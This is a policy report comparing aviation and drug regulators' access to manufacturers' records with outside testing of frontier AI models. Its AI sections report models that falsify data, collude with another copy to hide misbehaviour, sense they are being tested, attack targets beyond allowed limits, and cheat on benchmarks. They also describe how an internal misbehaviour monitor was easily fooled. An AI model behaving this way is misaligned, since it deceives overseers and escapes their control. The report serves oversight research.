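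These criteria would save an AI regulator less work than they save EASA. Much of an airliner resembles earlier designs that have flown for years. A new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and even its developer can't fully explain how it works, so many of its safety tests would probably fall into the highest class. The regulator's main reason to do less would be the developer's record.

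### Records that stay with the manufacturer

The FAA does not need to hold a copy of every record it has a right to see. It keeps the official project file at a federal site, but it can let the manufacturer store some of the design data and supporting evidence on its behalf if the two first sign an agreement. The manufacturer may not destroy these records and must make them available for production inspections, reviews of design changes or any other purpose the FAA considers necessary.

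FAA staff who choose not to read a document during certification can ask for it later. EASA also has the right to review any compliance data, including data on items it chose not to examine. This access continues into production. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections and tests* requires a company that holds or applies for a production certificate to let the FAA inspect its factories and technical data and witness tests, including tests at its suppliers.

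For AI, this arrangement may be more useful than the FDA's practice of collecting the whole file. Developers guard model weights closely, and a second copy on a government computer would give thieves another target. An inspector could instead examine the weights and test records on the developer's premises. That would work only if the developer had to keep both and could not refuse a later visit.

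### What a witness can and cannot establish

A regulator who watches a test may notice that the company repaired the test article halfway through or repeated a step until it worked, which an otherwise accurate report can leave out. A conformity inspection examines the article itself, so it can reveal that the workshop departed from the drawings even when the people writing the report did not know. An FAA pilot may also find an aircraft hard to control in a condition that the company's pilots, after hundreds of hours in the aircraft, no longer find difficult.

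However, witnesses see only the official tests. The results of a manufacturer's research and development flights are not part of the certification process, so it can practice privately and call the FAA when it expects to pass. A drug company, by contrast, must report every study of the drug that it sponsored. Private practice does limited harm in aviation, because a wing that finally holds its ultimate load is strong enough, provided that production wings match it. It would matter more for AI, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and a developer that knows the test can train the model to do well on it without making it much safer in other situations. An AI regulator would therefore want to see the record of earlier attempts as well as witness the final test.

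The witness also works from the approved plan. If the plan makes a mistaken assumption, such as how quickly a crew will recognise a fault, the manufacturer can follow every step and the witness can truthfully sign the record. Someone has to question the assumption earlier, when the manufacturer proposes its methods, and this takes engineers who understand the design well enough to see what the plan has left out.

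## Delegation to the manufacturer's staff and the Boeing 737 MAX

On a large aircraft project, many of the people who approve plans and judge results for the FAA work for the manufacturer. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the agency certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Democratic congressional staff investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

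### Who appoints, pays and supervises the delegates

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years. Under its older system, it individually appointed private engineers as "designated engineering representatives". Some were independent consultants and others worked for a manufacturer, but each had a contact at the FAA who oversaw the work.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it had fully introduced by 2009. The FAA now authorises a company to form a unit of its own staff, who make findings on the agency's behalf. During the MAX project Boeing had about 1,500 of these staff, then known as authorised representatives. Boeing chose them with little FAA involvement, paid them and supervised them. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists many routine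 enquiries but made it harder for representatives with concerns to reach them.

The FAA can dismiss a delegate but rarely does. In one case under the older system, more than three years passed between the agency's first concerns about an engineer's work and its decision not to renew the appointment.

The FAA remains responsible for the certificate, whoever makes the findings. It intended to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and have its own engineers review new or safety-critical ones. That plan depends on the FAA recognising which features are new or safety-critical, and it failed to recognise one such feature on the MAX.

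### How MCAS grew

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail.

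In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and in manoeuvres that airline flights seldom involve. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly when it approached a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 managers approved a version that worked at those speeds too and could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees.

Boeing had earlier put a more limited version of MCAS on an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two angle sensors, did not activate repeatedly, and let the pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, false readings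 triggered it four times in about six minutes.

Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should not be able to cause a catastrophe. But in its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor, and it expected pilots to be able to counteract one. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic".

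### What the FAA's specialists knew

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS. In a letter to the House committee, the company said its employees had repeatedly identified the system by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from regulators, but criticises how the company presented it.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name inside the company but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, "speed trim". An authorised representative agreed. The description was technically accurate, but it made MCAS sound familiar. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, whom the committee quotes, FAA engineers did not review MCAS in more detail because Boeing presented it as a modification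 that would activate only in limited conditions.

News of the 2016 redesign reached only some FAA offices. The office that oversaw Boeing learned of it only after the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had not updated the relevant certification plans. The group responsible for pilot training did not know either. On the day managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked this group for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and an official agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

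FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had been made more powerful, because the change affected tests they took part in. They did not tell the FAA offices that handled delegation and training, which were still relying on the old description.

### Which findings Boeing made

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

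The FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The inspector general wrote that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. This is the closest official figure in the House committee's account to the common claim that Boeing certified 96% of its own work, but it covers all four companies and the year after the FAA certified the MAX. It also counts all activities equally, whether a minor finding or the safety analysis of a flight-control system.

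### Missing information, missing expertise and conflict of interest

The evidence is strongest for missing information. The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and other countries' regulators to examine the certification. In passages that the House committee quotes, their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that Boeing's certification documents would not have made FAA staff aware of how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

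The panel believed that fully informed specialists would probably have required an "issue paper", a formal document about a point that needs special attention. It thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. None of the project's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS.

Boeing recorded the slow simulator reaction in an internal document in 2015 and repeated it in later versions until 2018, but never told the FAA. No rule specifically required it to. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the regulations. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established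 process. But limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as AVweb reported. For example, the guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models.

Boeing had applied to certify the MAX as a change to the 737, whose first version dates from 1967. Reviewers of such an application concentrate on the changes and the areas they affect. Experts told a Transportation Department committee that an application for an entirely new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, but the House committee thought it might have helped, because engineers would have had to consider MCAS together with the rest of the aircraft and its crew.

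Less direct evidence also suggests that the FAA lacked expertise. The office overseeing Boeing had one engineer for about every 60 authorised representatives, and only six of its 24 engineers were senior. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some were new to the work. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the international panel found that the FAA had assigned "an inadequate number" of specialists to the MAX's new design. In a later survey, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", although only a quarter of invited staff responded.

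If the panel was right that informed specialists would have investigated MCAS, the FAA had people capable of finding the problem. But the panel also suggested that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office may have taken too little part in the work to have the technical insight needed to assess compliance. A regulator that delegates heavily can therefore lose the knowledge it needs to check its delegates.

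In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 39% figure is the most quoted evidence of a conflict of interest, but it covers only the representatives who answered, not Boeing's whole workforce. This is a bad result for people who are supposed to act for the regulator, but it does not show that pressure changed any particular finding on the MAX.

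The House committee documented four cases in which representatives kept important matters from the FAA or went along with Boeing's handling of them, though not all four broke the agency's rules. One was the agreement in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim. Other representatives raised concerns within the company. In December 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and in 2016 another questioned its repeated activation. Their colleagues explained the concerns away, and the FAA never heard about them. Working for Boeing may have influenced the representatives, or they may simply have believed the answers. When an adviser to the representatives asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but in both crashes it kept operating.

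Boeing would have had a reason to play down MCAS even without delegation. A main goal of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training, and a prominent new system threatened that goal. Any applicant has similar reasons. Delegation made the problem worse by giving some of the regulator's work to Boeing's own employees. The inspector general's audit concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these delegates were "adequately independent", according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

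### Why regulators still delegate

The FAA delegates to manufacturers' staff because its own staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers usually know its product better than anyone else. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reasons. The safety record also supports delegation. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in the whole period.

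Delegation does not fully explain this, since maintenance, pilot training and air traffic control also improve safety, and many of the aircraft in service were older than the ODA system. But the record makes it hard to argue that delegation inevitably produces dangerous aircraft. The House committee thought past success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors made a narrower objection in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They opposed a plan to move staff from early involvement in projects to audits after certification. They argued that an audit months or years later was unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that the aircraft would already be carrying passengers by then. They wanted FAA engineers to continue providing a second check at the riskiest points of a project.

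### The 2020 Act and later Boeing aircraft

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. A company seeking to certify an airliner must now give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and must report changes to that information. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Since 2022, each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit has needed the agency's approval, and supervisors who interfere with members' work face civil penalties.

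These rules address the MCAS failures quite closely, but the manufacturer still employs the delegates. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising its unit, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

Certification of Boeing's later aircraft has been slow. The 777X, a large long-haul airliner, first flew in January 2020, but the FAA did not authorise the first official certification flights until July 2024. In October 2025 Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2027. The two remaining MAX variants, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, were still uncertified at the end of 2025. One reason was an engine anti-icing system that could overheat. Boeing had requested a temporary exemption for this system but later withdrew the request. The 2020 Act also required a modern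 crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022, but Congress exempted the two variants provided that Boeing added other safeguards, including a further source of angle-of-attack data. Technical faults contributed to these delays, so the delays alone do not show how much the FAA's scrutiny has improved.

After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

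### Knowing what to ask for

The FAA already had the legal powers it needed to prevent the MCAS failure. It could have demanded the simulator results, ordered more tests or kept both safety analyses for its own engineers. But officials did not know about the slow reaction in 2012, and most thought of MCAS as a small change to an old system, so they had no particular reason to use those powers.

The same could happen wherever developers test their own products, as frontier AI companies do. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and at the lower levels auditors depend more on what the company tells them. An auditor at those levels could be entitled to see a worrying test result but never learn that the test took place. To prevent this, the developer would need a duty to report, without being asked, changes since the last review, results that contradict a safety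 assumption, and objections from its own staff. The reviewer would also need engineers who follow the project closely enough to notice when a report is missing.

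## What outside AI testers are allowed to see and do

External testers of an AI model need access to the model and to what its developer knows about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts both kinds of access into levels, drawing on published test reports and on research with openly available models.

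### Access to the model

Without access before release, outside testers can test only the product that customers get. Its filters may block the questions they need to ask, and usage limits may keep their samples too small for a firm conclusion. Any dangerous ability they find is already available to customers.

Black-box access before release lets testers send prompts to the model and read its answers. Developers can make this more informative in several ways:

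- They can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests. When the ordinary model declines to explain how to break into a network, testers cannot tell whether it is unable or unwilling. The helpful-only version shows which.
- They can switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Testers can then compare the model alone with the model behind its filters.
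- They can show the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. It may reveal that the model failed on purpose or suspected a test.
- They can provide checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Even then, testers can only collect samples of a model's answers, so they can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000). A service that answers the same question millions of times would give the dangerous answer hundreds of times.

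Grey-box access may include log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Testers can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a dangerous answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for the model to produce it. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so they would have to repeat it for other versions of the answer.

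Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the testers' own examples. Safety training can suppress a model's ability without removing it. If a little fine-tuning brings the ability back, testers get a better idea of the worst the model could do. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune, including those whose weights anyone can download.

White-box access lets testers inspect the whole model. They can see and change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can also search for attacks systematically using gradients, which show how a small change in those numbers would alter the output. Activations may help reveal "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test. On openly available models, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. But according to Charnock and colleagues,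 outside testers had not tried these methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

### Information about the model

Developers can also give testers information that prompting the model would not reliably reveal. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into four kinds, and a developer can share each kind in more or less detail.

Information about training data helps testers guess what a model may have learned. A developer might only list the sensitive topics it included or excluded. It could also estimate how much hazardous material got past its filters, or let testers run controlled searches of the data.

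Testers also need to know how the developer will deploy the model. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before each conversation), the tools the model can use, and the scaffolding (software that lets the model carry out a long task in many steps). Better scaffolding can raise performance considerably without any change to the model.

A developer can give testers just a list of its safeguards, or it can also share its classifiers' error rates and thresholds, which help testers look for attacks the classifiers would miss. The fullest access includes the classifiers themselves and the hostile prompts the developer used to train them.

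The last kind of information is about the developer's own tests, the nearest equivalent to a drug company's trial data. Testers with the fullest access would see complete reports and transcripts, while those with the least get only assertions about the results. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This would have been useful if METR had badly underestimated the model and OpenAI had admitted it, but METR could not use the attestation to check OpenAI's methods or look for contrary results. An FDA reviewer who received a similar letter about unseen drug trials would have to ask for the trial data.

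Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model and information about it into three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, checkpoints, visible reasoning and removable filters | Mostly minimal, but with details of how the safeguards work and perform | Minor updates and low-risk models |
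| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | The developer's test methods and more detail on deployment settings | Models with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom forms of training and direct access to classifiers | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of training data | Models whose release depends on the results |

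Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards in the EU Code of Practice, the 2025 code through which developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires "appropriate" access but does not precisely define it. Developers should also give evaluation teams past test results where the risk and the method call for them. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the code and think developers could provide AL2 today. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently, and that companies may give testers access without disclosing it publicly.

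Extra access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. A tester with the full training data could still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that white-box methods, which examine the model's internals, might find. A tester with full access to those internals would still not know which tests the developer had already run.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank how much confidence an audit justifies. They recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as the baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It would give auditors more internal information and cover risks across the company as well as in a single model. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

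### What testers received for recent models

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as coding agents, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. It told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR had black-box access to the model, but it learned more about events inside OpenAI than it could have by prompting the model.

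METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But METR pointed out that if later models seemed to misbehave less, they might just have become better at evading the company's monitoring. Testers could not rule this out with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Several outside groups tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes access that varied from group to group.

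Apollo Research had access to a near-final checkpoint of Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought mentioned that it was being evaluated in up to half of the samples from Apollo's tests, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. It would have had much less reason to doubt the results if it had seen only Astra's answers.

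Apollo could not compare how aware Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were of being tested, because it had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, although METR had. In drug approval, access to patient records does not depend on which reviewer the company is dealing with.

UK AISI could read Astra's raw chain of thought too. It gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes attacked targets outside the challenge. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce this behaviour, its reasoning always covered what the challenge allowed, so it had not overlooked the limits. Its reasoning also often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI did not yet know how far this explained its actions.

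SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a pre-release version and a helpful-only version, with OpenAI's production classifiers off for the capability tests. It also tested two versions with safeguards on. Four private organisations tried to get around the safeguards, with grey-box access that showed them which stage had blocked an attempt. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own attackers could often also read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which the company says made weaknesses easier to find.

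In December, UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a new "cyber range", a simulated company network that models try to break into. The network had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. According to the institute's blog post, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models some extra access at the start.

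UK AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The results show what someone could do after stealing a model or defeating its safeguards, and how much depends on those safeguards working. They do not reflect what the models do in public use, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out. Testers have to measure the safeguards separately.

CAISI also tests some models with reduced safeguards. In 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. According to Charnock and colleagues, both companies have given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, classifier scores, content policies, and information about how the safeguards fit together and their known weaknesses.

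### Work inside the companies

Some of the deepest access in 2026 came from projects that were not tied to a model's release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI agents internally, and about some incidents they had not made public. This access let METR examine whether agents inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, a risk that product testing leaves out. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation.

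A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, which allowed a test that no one could have run by sending prompts to a finished model. The researcher took the place of a misbehaving AI agent and tried to defeat the software that monitors for severe misbehaviour. Disabling or fooling the software took only modest effort. But it would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's chain of thought.

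In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its premises for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and OpenAI staff answered their questions. OpenAI had planned only one visit, but invited the team back to clear up questions about the data and to provide a fuller set of transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this access.

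This resembles an FDA inspection in some ways, since the investigators worked from original records, found gaps and got more data. However, OpenAI decided which dates and questions the team could cover. It excluded its own investigation and earlier incidents in training. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

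METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. FDA inspectors don't have this concern because their access doesn't depend on companies inviting them back.

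The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were similar. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said both sides understood that OpenAI was reviewing the post only for confidentiality, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight" that the public could rely on.

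METR has since called for deeper access after incidents. According to The Decoder, it argues that investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away.

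### Compared with drug and aircraft regulators

The most generous AI arrangements cover parts of what drug and aircraft regulators receive, but not on a regular basis.

| Drug or aircraft practice | Closest AI practice in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA receives every study the company sponsored, with data on each patient in the main trials | OpenAI gave METR questionnaire answers and accounts of incidents, and later about 1,300 transcripts from one incident | A list of all the developer's tests, and a right to see the underlying runs |
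| FDA inspectors visit clinics and factories and copy records | METR staff have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Visits that the company cannot refuse or narrow |
| FAA inspectors check that the test article matches the drawings | The developer tells testers whether a checkpoint is final or near-final | Independent confirmation that the tested weights and filters are the ones released |
| Officials or their delegates watch the manufacturer's official tests, and FAA pilots repeat some flights | Testers run their own tests, sometimes with the developer's software | A regular opportunity to watch or repeat the tests that the developer relies on |

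AI testers have more access than drug and aircraft reviewers in one respect, because they can design their own experiments and run them thousands of times. The reviewers rely mostly on the company's tests. Apollo added 20,000 control runs to the 10,000 described above. When UK AISI reworded its hacking challenge to rule out using the internet more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs, down from 60 of 499. A drug reviewer would need a new trial to learn the effect of changing one line in a trial protocol.

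Outside testers can also investigate questions the developer never asked. UK AISI, for example, built its hacking test for Astra in response to recent cases of AI models attacking real software projects. AI testers therefore depend less on the developer's choice of tests than drug reviewers do, but they may spend much of their limited time rediscovering what the developer's staff already know.

### Submitting complete test records

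If developers had to submit the full records of their internal tests, reviewers could reanalyse the data under different assumptions, as FDA statisticians do. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much those assumptions can matter. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the time a person would need to do a software task that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

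METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A developer could truthfully publish any of them, just as a drug company could truthfully report results only for the patients who finished a trial. A reviewer with access to the individual runs could calculate all three.

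Reviewers would need transcripts as well as scores. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests partly because transcripts had revealed a flaw. The test did not specify how many of the five proteins in each question were correct, but some earlier checkpoints worked out from a label in the test's files that only one was. On a cybersecurity benchmark, Astra got a perfect score, but in one task it had failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and succeeded with another one it remembered. OpenAI disclosed both problems itself, and an outsider without the transcripts would have had little chance of finding them.

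A workable duty to record tests would first have to define a test. A drug trial is easy to identify because it has a protocol and a first patient, but AI developers test checkpoints constantly, often informally. The duty could cover every run that measures a listed dangerous capability or a safeguard, on any checkpoint of a model above a certain size. The developer's systems would automatically log each run with the exact checkpoint, software, settings, transcript and scoring rule. The developer would also have to name the main measure in advance for tests that inform a release. As in aviation, the records could stay on the developer's premises.

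Reviewers would also need the capacity to read what they received. The Hugging Face investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts covering a few days of activity, and METR says they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A regulator that received every run from every developer would have the same problem on a much larger scale, and a developer could comply fully and still hide an important result among the rest.

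A developer could evade the duty more directly by testing outside the logging system, since an AI test is much easier to hide than a drug trial. Inspectors could interview staff and compare the logs with records of computer use. This would make large-scale evasion risky, but an unlogged test of a few hundred prompts would be very hard to detect.

The duty therefore looks practical for formal tests but much weaker for informal ones. Developers already write up the formal tests. For example, OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarises a longer internal report that the company's leaders used in deciding on release. A regulator could start by requiring such reports and the test runs behind them. METR has reviewed some companies' internal risk assessments, including one by Anthropic.

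### Witnessing and rerunning the developer's tests

An inspector who watched an AI test would mostly see text appearing on a screen, and would usually learn more by running the test again. Rerunning it uses only computing time, so it would be far cheaper than repeating a drug trial or breaking a second aircraft wing in a strength test.

A fair rerun of a developer's test would need the same weights, instructions, tools, filters and limits on how long the model may work. The tester would also need the developer's scaffolding, or a guide to it like the one OpenAI gave METR. Otherwise, a lower score might just mean the tester set up the model badly.

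The tester would have to repeat the test often enough to separate real differences from luck. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network. The earlier one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two were equally good, the later one would still finish at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The later checkpoint also solved a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no earlier model had solved that network.

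Outside testers could rerun some tests only on the developer's own systems, much as FAA pilots fly the manufacturer's aircraft. For example, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, and tested whether Astra could sabotage reconstructed versions of the company's internal services. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, which suggests that a company can arrange this kind of access when it wants to.

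Rerunning a test proves little if the tested model differs from the one customers get. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI received the newer Mythos checkpoint about a month after the model's launch. Anyone relying on the launch results would have underestimated the newer checkpoint.

A company can change a model's filters without changing its weights. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it changed the safeguards to fix a problem and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber attacks of this kind. But UK AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This is like an aircraft maker changing a plane after it was tested, with the regulator having to take the maker's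 word that the change worked.

A checksum of the weights would not reveal a change to the filters. Freezing the filters would be a mistake, because a developer that discovers a new attack should block it at once. The developer could instead report each change and which earlier results it affects, and testers would repeat the affected tests. Testers could also send a sample of the original prompts to the public service after release and compare the answers with the earlier ones. That would catch large differences, but not ones that appear only in rare situations.

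A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed its employees' past tasks with Astra, the model's chain of thought showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which involved several models. Aviation has no existing answer to this problem, because a wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Repeating the same test exactly would reproduce the misleading result. Testers would need access to the chain of thought, more realistic tests and records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

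A regulator could introduce reruns sooner than full records, because it could start with a few tests the developer cites to support a release. But a developer is unlikely to cite a test that went badly, so reruns could not replace full records.

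## How long reviewers have

FDA reviewers usually have between eight months and a year to examine an application for a new kind of drug, and the company cannot sell the drug until they approve it. An external tester of an AI model often has a week or less, and the developer can then release the model even if the tester has not finished.

### The FDA's clocks

The shortest of the FDA's main review periods comes before the first trial on people. If the agency does not impose a clinical hold within 30 days, the company may begin the trial without a letter of permission.

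Reviewers have longer for a new drug application, and here the drug stays off the market if the agency runs late. If the drug contains an active ingredient the FDA has never approved, officials first have 60 days to accept the application. After those 60 days, they aim to decide within 10 months, or within 6 months for a "priority" drug, one that would significantly improve on existing treatments. The company therefore waits about 12 months in all, or about 8 for a priority drug.

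The FDA aims to meet these goals for 90% of applications. They come from *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a set of commitments the agency worked out with the industry and others under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). The agency can meet a goal by issuing a complete response letter instead of an approval.

Several things can stop or extend the review:

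- The FDA can refuse to file an incomplete application. The company may insist on a review anyway, but officials will then generally not look at amendments or ask for missing information.
- A major amendment, such as a new trial report or a reanalysis of an old trial, can add three months. The FDA should normally extend the review only if the new material could lead to approval in the same cycle.
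- Officials may discover a factory they need to inspect that the company left off its list. This can also add three months, but the agency can grant only one extension per cycle.
- A complete response letter ends the cycle. If the company resubmits, a new clock of two or six months starts, depending on the kind of resubmission.

Reviewers usually know something about an application before it arrives. The agency encourages companies to meet the review team at least two months before applying. At that meeting, the two sides agree on what a complete application will contain. The company may send a few minor items up to 30 days late, but not the report of a phase 3 trial. By day 74, officials write to the company about any problems they noticed while deciding whether to accept the application. They call with an update around the middle of the review and hold a meeting near the end.

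In fiscal year 2025 the median time to approval was 12.0 months for standard applications and 8.0 months for priority ones, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The National Academies' *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures* lists the goals for fiscal 1998 as 12 months and 6 months from the day the application arrived. Reviewers now have two months longer for priority applications than they had then.

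### Fees and staff

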